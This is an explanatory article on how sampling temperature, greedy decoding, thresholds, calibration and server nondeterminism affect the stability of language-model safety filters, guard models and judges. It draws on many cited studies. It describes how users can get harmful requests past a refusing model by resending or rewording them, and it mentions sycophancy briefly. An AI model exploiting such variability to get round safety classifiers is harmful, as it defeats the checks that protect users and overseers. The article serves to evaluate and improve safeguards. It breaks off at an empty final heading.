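# Sampling temperature and ensembles as stabilisers of language-model classifiers in safety-critical use

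## How a language model classifies, and what a stable verdict is

A large language model is a program that continues text. With a suitable instruction, it also works as a classifier, which takes one input (an item) and returns one label from a short list (a verdict). Companies use such classifiers to block dangerous messages, and developers use them to grade a new model's answers in a safety test. A chatbot does much the same when a patient asks how urgently they need a doctor. A wrong verdict in any of these uses can do harm, and the same item can get different verdicts on different runs. To reduce this variation, developers commonly lower the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the output, or combine several verdicts into one by a vote or an average.

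Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "My neighbour's dog barks all night. What could I put in its food to keep it quiet?" The user may want a mild sedative or may want to poison the dog. A safety filter labels the message unsafe, and the chatbot refuses. A minute later the user sends the same message again, the filter labels it safe, and the chatbot answers. The filter has not changed, but its verdicts differ because a random draw inside it came out differently.

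Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2025), in *An Overview of Model Uncertainty and Variability in LLM-Based Sentiment Analysis*, recorded the same effect on a harmless task. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 times to rate one restaurant review from 0 (entirely negative) to 1 (entirely positive). The ratings ran from 0.3 to 0.6, so a cut-off at 0.5 would have classed the review as negative in some runs and positive in others.

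### From scores to a label

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token.

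For a classifier with two labels, only two of the scores matter much. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) applies the softmax to just those two. With u as the score of the "unsafe" token and s as the score of the "safe" token:

P(unsafe) = e^u / (e^u + e^s)

The result depends only on the gap between u and s. If the dog message gets scores of 2.0 for "unsafe" and 1.6 for "safe", the probability of the label "unsafe" is about 0.60, and about two runs in five will come out "safe". The gap must be about 4.6 for the more likely label to have a probability of 0.99.

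A developer can avoid random sampling by using greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, or by ignoring the label and using the probability. Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a catalogue page for one of Meta's safety classifiers, describes how to treat the first token's probability as an "unsafe" score and compare it with a threshold. An item that scores 0.60 is still close to a threshold of 0.5, however. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested whether labels change when a text is reworded without changing its meaning. For the same Meta classifier, the label changed in 83% of cases where the original score was between 0.25 and 0.75, 50% where the text had scored as confidently unsafe, and 0.25% where it had scored as confidently safe. So an extreme score makes a verdict steady from run to run, but gives little assurance that the verdict will stay the same when someone rewords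 the request.

### Guard models, judges and refusals

A guard model is a language model trained to label inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the instruction for Llama Guard 4, which contains a list of forbidden categories and the conversation, and requires the first line of the output to read "safe" or "unsafe". If the label is "unsafe", a second line lists the violated categories. The verdict depends on a single token. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) criticises this design, arguing that nothing in the training objective requires the model to account for the rest of the input. In its tests, a phrase such as "credit card details" could dominate the verdict, and moving the phrase within the prompt could reverse it.

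Some guard models have a label for doubtful items. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one that can also label content "controversial" when its harmfulness depends on context or on the operator's policy. The operator then chooses whether to count that label as unsafe or safe. The dog message could reasonably get this label.

A judge is a general language model prompted to give a verdict or a score on a text, often another model's answer. Many judges write out their reasoning before the verdict. Specialised models can also reason first. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a safety classifier that takes a written policy and a piece of content, produces a chain of reasoning, and then gives a conclusion. This is slow, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content the model assesses.

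When a judge reasons before giving its verdict, each token of the reasoning is sampled at random and shifts the probabilities of the tokens after it. The overall probability of a verdict is therefore its average probability across all the lines of reasoning the judge might have produced, weighted by how likely each was. Suppose 60% of the possible reasonings about the dog message arrive at poison and 40% at a sedative, and that each nearly determines the label. The final token will then have a probability near 0.99 on every run, but the verdicts will still split 60 to 40 between runs. The label's probability is a fair guide to stability in a guard model that answers at once, but it can be badly misleading for a judge that reasons first.

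A chatbot that refuses a request has also classified it, but without outputting a label, so counting refusals requires a second classifier to label the replies. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, across four temperatures and five random seeds. A judge sorted every reply into refuse, partial or comply. Between 18% and 28% of the requests, depending on the model, got more than one label.

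Some of that variation came from the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B produced five byte-identical replies to 154 of the requests, and the judge still gave mixed labels to nine of those 154 sets. It did the same for one of 643 such sets from Llama 3.1 8B. The choice of classes affected the variation more. With three labels, an average of 24.9% of requests changed label. That fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial answers as compliance, and to 11.4% when they counted as refusals.

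### Vote share, flip rate and agreement

The vote share, p, is the probability that one run of a given model gives the correct verdict on an item. The filter above has a vote share of 0.60 on the dog message if the message is unsafe under the operator's policy, and 0.40 if it is safe.

If a model chooses between two labels and each independent run is correct with probability p, two runs disagree when exactly one of them is correct. Either run can be the correct one, so the probability of disagreement is 2p(1−p). It is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.5, and falls to about 0.02 at p = 0.99. The formula gives the same value for p and 1−p, such as 0.48 at both p = 0.6 and p = 0.4, so an operator can use the disagreement rate to estimate how close p is to 0.5 but not which label is correct.

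The flip rate is the share of items that get more than one verdict over repeated runs, and it rises with the number of runs. An item gets the same verdict every time only if all n runs are right or all n are wrong. If each run is independently right with probability p, the chance that the item flips is 1 − pⁿ − (1−p)ⁿ.

| Vote share of the item | Flips within 2 runs | Within 5 runs | Within 20 runs |
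|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (or 0.01) | 2% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.9 (or 0.1) | 18% | 41% | 88% |
| 0.6 (or 0.4) | 48% | 91% | over 99% |

A flip rate therefore means very little without the number of runs, and the literature also uses the term in a second sense. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI judges compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each and reported a mean "flip rate" of 13.6%, meaning the share of runs that depart from an item's majority verdict. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on only 8 of the 29 pairs, and GPT-4.1-mini on only 10, so in the sense used here their flip rates over 50 runs are 72% and 66%. Most pairs were fairly steady (the median pair had 4% or 6% of runs in the minority, depending on the judge), but a few came close to a coin toss and raised the mean. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality and shuffled their order between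 runs, so ordinary use may well show less variation.

Agreement between runs is the chance that two runs give an item the same verdict, averaged over items. When one label is rare, chance alone produces high agreement. A program that flags 1% of items at random on each run agrees with itself 98% of the time. Researchers therefore often report a kappa statistic, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), for example, applies Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two ratings, to five runs of the same model.

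### Stable is not the same as accurate

A classifier that always outputs "safe" has a flip rate of zero but misses every harmful item. Real systems can come close to this. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, ran three moderation systems five times each on 258 counselling transcripts. Few cases varied between runs, and most of those kept the same overall verdict. Yet recall, the share of harmful items that a system catches, was 0.09 for OpenAI's system, 0.03 for Google's and 0.34 for Meta's. Meta's figure is less impressive than it looks, because about 90% of its system's flags fell under "specialized advice", a category that includes much of what therapists ordinarily do. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports that a judge can repeat its own scores closely and still agree only weakly with human raters.

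The error itself splits into two parts. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, give the algebra for any outcome that is either right or wrong. Write q for the probability of error, which is 1−p. Then:

q = q² + q(1−q)

The term q² is the squared bias, the systematic part, and q(1−q) is the variance, the part that changes between runs. The variance is half of the two-run disagreement 2p(1−p), so anyone can estimate it by running the classifier again, whereas estimating the bias requires labelled data.

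Two classifiers can each be right 90% of the time but differ in how much of their error shows up in repeated runs. If one has a vote share of 0.9 for the correct answer on every item, its error of 0.10 consists of 0.01 squared bias and 0.09 variance, and repeated runs would expose almost all of it. If the other is always right on nine items in ten and always wrong on the tenth, its error of 0.10 is all squared bias, and its answers would agree perfectly across a thousand runs.

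Lowering the temperature and voting over repeated runs of one model both reduce the variance, but this does not always reduce the error. Both methods push each item towards the verdict the model already gives most often. An item where the correct verdict has a vote share of 0.6 therefore tends to become reliably right, while one where it has a share of 0.4 tends to become reliably wrong. A panel of different models can also reduce some of the systematic error if the models make mistakes on different items.

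Buvanesh and colleagues measured the split between bias and variance when two open models ranked their own solutions to mathematics, coding and puzzle problems, a task not closely related to safety. As the models used more computation to evaluate the solutions, variance generally fell, while bias fell at first and then levelled off. By extrapolation, bias would make up 91% to 99% of the remaining error.

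### What makes a use safety-critical

A classifier of harm can miss a case, by labelling a harmful or urgent item harmless, or raise a false alarm over a harmless one. In most safety work, one of these mistakes is much more harmful than the other. *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, so it launched one model with filters that it knew would block many legitimate biology questions. Similarly, according to *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei*, the trauma committee of the American College of Surgeons recommends that at most 5% of cases be undertriaged, but suggests that overtriage of up to 35% may be acceptable. Plain accuracy and flip rates count both kinds of mistake equally.

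Harmful items are also rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 500 in a million, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. It will find 495 of the 500 and wrongly flag 9,995 others, so fewer than one flag in twenty is correct. Rarity also hides instability. If the verdict on each of the 500 were a coin toss and every other verdict were stable, two runs over the whole million would disagree on about 250 messages, or 0.025%. An operator who looked only at overall agreement would see an almost perfectly stable system. Even the correct label can be in doubt. When OpenAI had clinicians rate the model's responses to such conversations, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

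How much a single flipped verdict matters depends on how the verdict is used. A safety test before a model's release may average over a thousand items, which cancels most of the random variation. The variation does not cancel if one critical failure is enough to stop the release, or for a patient, who usually asks once.

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, on 60 scenarios written by physicians. The researchers ran each scenario once in each of 16 variations, for a total of 960 conversations. The tool recommended too little urgency in more than half of the cases that physicians had judged to be emergencies. In one asthma case, it listed early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but advised waiting. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*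 (2026) argues that some of the failures may have come from the test's format, which forced a graded recommendation into one of four letters and banned clarifying questions. Because the test included no exact repeats, its results also cannot show whether an error happened by chance in sampling or would happen every time.

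## What lowering the temperature does to a verdict

The program divides every token's score by the sampling temperature, T, applies a softmax to turn the results into probabilities, and draws a token. At T = 1 the scores stay the same. A smaller T widens the gaps between them, which makes the most likely token even more likely. Division by zero is undefined, so software usually uses greedy decoding when T = 0.

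### Two labels and one token

Take a guard model that answers "unsafe" or "safe" with its first token, and call the scores of those tokens u and s. At temperature T the probability of "unsafe" is e^(u/T) / (e^(u/T) + e^(s/T)). Now suppose that the correct label, whichever it is, has probability p at T = 1. The two exponentials then stand in the ratio p to 1−p, and dividing the scores by T raises each exponential to the power 1/T. The correct label's new probability is

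p_T = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1−p)^(1/T))

The effect is easier to see in odds, p/(1−p), because sampling at temperature T raises the odds to the power 1/T. A vote share of 0.6 means odds of 1.5 to 1. At T = 0.5 the odds become 1.5², or 2.25 to 1, which is a probability of 0.69. At T = 0.2 the probability is 0.88, and at T = 0 it is 1. An item that starts at 0.4 falls to 0.31, 0.12 and 0 at the same temperatures.

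| Correct label's probability at T = 1 | At T = 0.5 | At T = 0.2 | At T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | over 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0 |

The message about the neighbour's dog had a probability of 0.60 for "unsafe", so a filter that samples from the model's probabilities blocks it three times in five. With greedy decoding, the filter blocks it every time. This eliminates the filter's misses if the operator's policy counts the message as unsafe, but makes the filter wrong every time if the policy counts it as safe. The operator can't tell from the model's scores which case applies, because the scores are the same in both.

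Close calls change very little until the temperature is almost zero. A verdict with a probability of 0.51 at T = 1 only reaches 0.55 at T = 0.2, where two runs still disagree about half the time. Greedy decoding settles the verdict, but based on a gap of 0.04 between two scores, which a small change in the wording of the message could easily reverse.

Lowering the temperature can raise or lower average accuracy. If three items have vote shares of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 for the correct verdict, a run gets 1.7 of them right on average at T = 1 and exactly one at T = 0. If the shares are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, the average rises from 1.3 to two. Lowering the temperature therefore helps when the model favours the correct verdict on most of the items it is unsure about, and a developer needs labelled data to find out whether it does.

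### When reasoning comes before the verdict

The formula describes a single draw. If a judge writes out its reasoning first, the temperature affects every token, and the program never compares the total probabilities of the two verdicts. Greedy decoding picks the most likely next token at each step, but this can still lead to the less likely verdict.

Suppose a judge can begin its reasoning about the dog message in three ways. With probability 0.4 it starts from the user's lost sleep, concludes that the user wants a mild sedative, and returns "safe". With probability 0.3 it starts from the law on animal cruelty, and with probability 0.3 from the danger of drugged food, and both lead to "unsafe". At T = 1 the judge calls the message unsafe on 60% of runs. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable opening, which is the sedative one, so the verdict is "safe" every time.

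If each opening is a single draw, "unsafe" falls gradually, from 60% of runs at T = 1 to 53% at T = 0.5 and 32% at T = 0.2. The one-token formula instead gives a rise to 69% and then 88%. Even the majority verdict of a reasoning judge may change with temperature, so an operator has to measure the judge again at each new temperature.

The same thing can happen without any reasoning if a model can spell a verdict in more than one way. If "unsafe" and "Unsafe" each have a probability of 0.3 and "safe" has 0.4, greedy decoding outputs "safe" even though the two spellings of "unsafe" have a combined probability of 0.6. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) avoids this by adding the probabilities of all the tokens that stand for "yes" and dividing by the total for "yes" and "no".

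### A threshold on the label's probability

A developer who can read the model's probability for "unsafe" doesn't need to sample a label. *Auditing the Judge* calls a sampled yes-or-no verdict a "one-bit degradation" of the probability behind it. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.97 will both usually produce the label "unsafe", which doesn't show the difference between them.

With two single-token labels, greedy decoding is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5, which is right only if a missed case and a false alarm do equal harm and the probabilities can be trusted. If one missed case is as bad as λ false alarms, flagging an item with probability p of being harmful does less expected harm than letting it through when λp > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + λ). If a missed case is ten times as bad, the threshold should be about 0.09. A harmful message with a score of 0.4 would get past greedy decoding every time and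 past sampling at T = 1 on three runs in five, but the lower threshold would always catch it. The lower threshold would also raise a false alarm on every harmless message that scores between 0.09 and 0.5.

Fixing a threshold removes the random draw just as greedy decoding does, so the operator gets the same steadiness and can also choose which mistake to make more often. How much that choice matters is clear from Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, who ran six general models and four guard models on about 1,400 items from seven safety test sets, half of them harmful. Hu weighs the errors with a cost per item:

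R = (1−π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here π is the share of items that are harmful. OLMo-2-7B raised false alarms on 10% of harmless items and missed 54% of harmful ones, while Qwen2.5-32B raised false alarms on 19% and missed 9%. If 5% of the traffic is harmful and both errors are weighted equally, the formula gives 0.12 for OLMo and 0.18 for Qwen, where lower is better. If a miss is given ten times as much weight as a false alarm, the figures are 0.36 and 0.22, and Qwen does better.

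Probabilities are not always available. Hu could not read them for OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, a reasoning model whose interface does not return them, and *Auditing the Judge* had to work around a commercial interface that returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. A developer can instead ask the model to state its confidence. Hu found that for all six general models, a stated confidence from 1 to 10 matched accuracy better than the label probabilities did, though it is a coarser measure.

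For judges that give a score, averaging over the whole distribution of scores is the equivalent of reading the probability. If a judge rating harm from 1 to 5 puts a probability of 0.4 on 2, 0.3 on 4 and 0.3 on 5, greedy decoding returns 2, while the mean is 3.5. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that the mean consistently did better than the most likely score, whether the judge rated answers singly, in pairs or in lists. Written reasoning narrowed the advantage, because it often made the distribution so sharp that the mean and the most likely score nearly coincided. Leaving the reasoning out often improved the results. A reasoning judge's uncertainty also appears mostly as differences between runs, so a threshold on the sharp distribution from one run captures little of it.

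### Sampling temperature and temperature scaling

A threshold of 0.09 makes sense only if a score of 0.09 means roughly a 9% chance of harm. A classifier with that property is well calibrated. Researchers usually measure miscalibration by the expected calibration error, which they compute by sorting items into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins.

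The standard correction is temperature scaling, which is easily confused with sampling temperature. The developer takes a finished model and a set of labelled examples, divides every score by a single number T, and chooses the T that makes the resulting probabilities fit the labels best. *Guarding the Meaning* gives the formula for two labels, which is the same as the sampling formula above. But sampling temperature controls how a program draws tokens, while temperature scaling corrects a reported probability and involves no draw.

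The two adjustments also tend to move probabilities in opposite directions. A developer who wants steady labels lowers the sampling temperature towards 0, which pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1. Language-model classifiers are mostly overconfident already, so the fitted T usually lies above 1 and pulls probabilities towards 0.5. Hu fitted values between 2.7 and 9.0 for the six general models, which cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. At T = 5, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.71.

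Changing the temperature never changes a verdict at a threshold of 0.5, because it raises the odds to a positive power, which cannot move them across 1 to 1. *Guarding the Meaning* proves this and confirms it on six guard models. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.17 and left the accuracy at 72.45%. Among responses that the model had labelled unsafe, a harmless rewording changed the label in 59.09% of cases both before and after scaling. For ShieldGemma 9B, a guard model from Google, scaling cut the calibration error from 0.48 to 0.38, but the model was still right on only 47.6% of the items. Scaling did little for IBM's Granite Guardian models, which were already fairly well calibrated, and slightly worsened the calibration of the smaller one.

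At any other threshold, temperature scaling does change decisions. Suppose the fitted T is 5 and the operator wants to flag everything with at least a 9% chance of harm. A raw score of 0.001 looks negligible, but it corresponds to a corrected probability of 0.20, well above the threshold. An operator who applied the 9% rule to the raw scores of such a model would let through many items that the rule should catch. (The example assumes that one value of T fits scores as extreme as that, which a developer would have to check.)

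Calibration also depends on how common harmful items are. Half the items in Hu's test set are harmful, a proportion rarely found in real traffic. If a score of 0.9 is correct on balanced data and only 1% of real traffic is harmful, the odds of 9 to 1 shrink by a factor of 99, and the true probability is about 0.08. This assumes that the harmful and harmless items in the test resemble those in the traffic, which is doubtful. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) raises a more basic problem, which is that temperature scaling needs a labelled validation set, and a moderation system facing unfamiliar users and models may not have one.

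### How much steadier verdicts become

The most detailed measurements of sampling temperature in a safety task come from Larsen, whose study of refusals supplied some of the flip rates in the previous section. The paper, revised in October 2026, separates variation between runs at the same temperature from variation between temperatures. Each model answered each request five times at each temperature, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled the answers. The table gives the percentage of requests whose five answers did not all get the same label.

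| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 | 7.8 |
| T = 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 | 13.9 |
| T = 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 | 16.8 |
| T = 1 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 | 19.4 |

More than half of the average rise comes between T = 0 and T = 0.3, so a developer who picks a low temperature such as 0.3 loses much of the benefit of T = 0. The benefit varies by model. Going from T = 1 to T = 0 removed about four-fifths of the flips in Llama 3.1 8B but only a third in Qwen 3 8B. Every model still flipped some verdicts at T = 0, for reasons explained in the next section.

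A flip rate counts a request as unstable even if only one run in five differs. To find out how misleading a single run is, Larsen compared single runs of Llama 3.1 8B with the majority label over all five runs at the same temperature. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model did the labelling in this comparison.

| | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single runs that match the five-run majority | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |

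At T = 1, about one request in ten gets a label that the model would not usually give it. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because each single run is one of the five that determine the majority label, so a request that splits three to two still counts as 60% agreement. Larsen calls the majority label the "ground truth", but it is only the model's own most frequent behaviour, so a model that complied with all 876 harmful requests on every run would score 100%.

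The instability was concentrated in copyright requests. Larsen sorted the requests into categories by keyword and counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 runs, over all temperatures, agreed on a label. By that standard, 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Nearly half of the answers to copyright requests were compliant. Larsen suggests that instability is concentrated where the boundary of harm is ambiguous, as it is for a request to reproduce a passage from a book. If so, a clearer policy on copyright might stabilise these models more than a lower temperature would. The averages in the table also depend heavily on the mix of requests, and a test set without copyright items would probably have shown much less instability.

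Some of the flips came from the judge. Claude 3.5 Haiku ran at its default temperature of 1.0 throughout, even when it labelled answers that the models had produced at T = 0. Nine of Qwen 2.5 7B's 81 apparent flips at T = 0 were sets of identical answers that the judge labelled inconsistently. The judge may have caused more, because this check only works when all five answers match exactly. Flip rates also depended on which judge was used. The two judges gave the same label to 89.1% of the answers they both labelled, and Llama 3.1 8B's overall flip rate was 27.3% with one and 32% with the other. For the two models that both judges labelled, counting only the answers they agreed on lowered the flip rate from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against treating this difference as a measure of judge noise, since judges are also likely to disagree on borderline answers.

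Random variation lets a user resend a request until the model complies. For 454 combinations of a request and a model, at least one of the 20 answers was compliant. Larsen estimated that a user would need a median of two attempts to get such an answer, and that five attempts would be enough in 69% of these combinations. Greedy decoding removes most of the benefit of resending the same request. It does not protect against requests whose greedy answer is compliant, and a user can still reword the others.

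Yagubyan found a similar pattern when testing judges on general questions. On average, 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's runs disagreed with the majority verdict for their question at T = 1, compared with 2.8% at T = 0. For GPT-4.1-mini, the share fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%, and seven of the 29 questions still got mixed verdicts at T = 0. These percentages are shares of runs, so they are not comparable with Larsen's flip rates.

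The comparison slightly favours T = 0, because Yagubyan used ten runs per question there and 50 at T = 1. If verdicts were coin tosses, the less common one would make up about 38% of ten runs on average and about 44% of 50. Shuffling the order of the two answers between runs works against T = 0, because GPT-4o-mini in particular tended to favour whichever came first. A deterministic judge that always picked the first answer would choose each answer about half the time. One question did split 50–50 for GPT-4.1-mini at T = 0. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to the provider's computing system, but the shuffled order may explain part of it.

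Raising the temperature can make a judge's scores much noisier without upsetting its ranking of items. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a judge score answers from −10 to +10 for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They used 30 answers, ten each from texts written to be hostile, neutral or extremely flattering, and had the judge score each answer five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of an answer's five scores rose from 0.07 at T = 0 to 0.59 at T = 0.5 and 1.01 at T = 1. The rank correlation between the mean scores and the intended levels stayed between 0.88 and 0.89.

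That is reassuring for comparing groups of answers, but less so for deciding about a single one. The correlation uses the mean of five scores, which averages away much of the noise, and the three kinds of answer were far apart by design. In a larger sample from the same study, the hostile answers averaged −9.2 and the neutral ones 6.0. A spread of one point hardly matters when groups are about 15 points apart, but it would change many verdicts if the operator acted on every answer that scored above 6.

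### Whether accuracy moves as well

Larsen and Yagubyan measured stability and had no human labels to check the verdicts against. Larsen's requests were all harmful, however, so compliance can serve as a rough measure of error, and it did not fall along with the flip rate. The models complied least at T = 1, on 3.0% of runs, where they were also least stable. Larsen suspects that high temperatures produce less coherent answers that fail to help, so this result is not a reason to raise the temperature.

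In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models label news summaries as consistent or inconsistent with the original article, then compared the labels with human ones. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracy on each class, dropped slightly when they switched sampling off.

| Model | Single sampled run (mean ± standard deviation) | No sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% ± 2.06 | 58.4% |
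| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% ± 0.50 | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4% ± 0.32 | 79.2% |

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that removing the variation hurts performance. That seems too strong, since none of the drops is larger than the ordinary spread between sampled runs. The figures do rule out a large gain. Llama 3.1 was very inconsistent on this task (agreement between its runs was only 0.33, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and fixing its answers did not make it more accurate.

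A majority of three sampled runs did better than greedy decoding for all three models. For a one-token classifier that would be slightly surprising, because greedy decoding gives the same verdict as a very large vote. Two of these models reason before they answer, and their greedy paths may sometimes have ended in the less likely verdict, as in the example of the three openings. The published averages cannot confirm this explanation, and items with a vote share just under 0.5 could produce the same result.

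Studies of scoring have found equally small effects. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared model scores with the average scores of 12 graduate students on 150 items, which included toxicity and moral judgements. They ran two of their judges at four temperatures and measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical. On a scale from 0 to 5, the agreement was:

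| Judge | T = 0.1 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.760 | 0.765 | 0.741 | 0.744 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.810 | 0.820 | 0.788 | 0.782 |

Lower temperatures do slightly better here, but the advantage does not hold on other scales. When the judges scored from 0 to 100, Gemini agreed best with the students at T = 1. The choice of scale mattered at least as much as temperature. At T = 0.4, moving Llama from a 0–5 scale to a 0–10 scale lowered its agreement from 0.765 to 0.694, a larger difference than any change in temperature produced on the 0–5 scale.

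*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) lets us compare the size of random and systematic errors. DeepSeek-V3.2 marked 1,151 physics answers at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and the researchers compared its marks with human ones. Without a solution to consult, its average error was between 0.185 and 0.197 of the available marks, depending on the temperature. A correct solution lowered the error to about 0.11, and a false one raised it to between 0.358 and 0.369. Changing the temperature moved the error by little more than 0.01, while replacing a correct solution with a false one roughly tripled it. Human markers differed from one another by 0.051.

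A judge's inconsistency can come from how the model judges rather than from randomness in its output, and lowering the temperature does not remove that kind. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures how unstable a judge's preferences are within pairs of answers, with 0 meaning perfect stability. On its harder test set, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.378 or 0.379 at all five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) likewise reports that a judge's temperature had a relatively minor effect on its verdicts about whether answers were correct. Larger judges tended to agree better with the exact solution.

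Larsen leaves open whether larger models behave the same way. These results include some larger models, but they mostly concern marking and rating, which are different from deciding whether to refuse. For guard models that answer with a single token, the formula at the start of this section applies directly, and greedy decoding should leave very little random variation.

Hu's results fit that expectation for general models that gave their verdict as a single letter. With greedy decoding, the false-alarm and miss rates barely moved between three random seeds, with a standard deviation of at most 0.012 in any combination of model and test set. Some verdicts could have flipped in ways that cancelled out, but not many at that level. The models still made very different mistakes from one another. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of harmless items, including a sentence about coming out to one's parents,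 while OLMo-2-7B passed a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. The dedicated guard models raised fewer false alarms than the average general model, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the balance between false alarms and misses reversed in 4 of 12 combinations of model and test set, even with the same items and greedy decoding.

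## Why verdicts still vary at temperature zero, and models without the setting

The same message can still get different verdicts at temperature zero, even though greedy decoding involves no random draw. Larsen's models changed their label on an average of 7.8% of requests at T = 0. This happens because the model's scores vary slightly from run to run, even when every setting stays the same. This variation, called nondeterminism, comes mostly from the way servers do arithmetic. Operators who run a model on their own hardware can remove it, but customers of commercial services cannot. Customers can also no longer set the temperature on some recent commercial models.

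### From a rounding error to a different verdict

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round the result of every addition. The order in which numbers are added can therefore affect the total. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, includes a short program that adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals.

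Each token's score comes from many such sums, some with thousands of terms. A graphics processor (GPU) computes them on many cores at once, and for speed a server handles requests from several users together in a batch. Each core can compute whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then add the partial totals. Splitting a sum changes the order of the additions, so a message's scores depend slightly on how many other messages the server is handling at the time.

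Thinking Machines Lab argues that scores vary because of the other requests a server is handling, and not, as is often claimed, because the cores work in parallel and may finish in a different order each time. Repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave results identical to the last bit, and the software that runs a language model normally contains no step whose result depends on which core finishes first. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests will return exactly the same scores, but users can't control the other requests, so the scores vary for them. A developer who tests a filter by sending one message at a time to an idle server may get identical scores every time, then see them vary under real traffic.

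The differences are tiny and usually have no effect, because the most likely token is well ahead of the next, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Many models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers just above 2 are about 0.016 apart. A label with a probability of 0.51 leads by a score gap of only 0.04, less than three of those steps, so rounding a few numbers the other way can reverse the verdict. The verdict on the message about the neighbour's dog, with a gap of 0.4, is much less likely to flip.

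In a longer text, one changed token alters the input for every token after it. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and let it write 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", and the texts diverged further from there.

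A guard model that answers with its first token can diverge between runs only at that token, while a judge that reasons first may have hundreds of tokens at which to diverge. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences in early tokens can lead reasoning models into different chains of thought and affect their accuracy. Changing the number or version of GPUs can have the same effect as changing the batch size.

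### How often the verdict changes with the text

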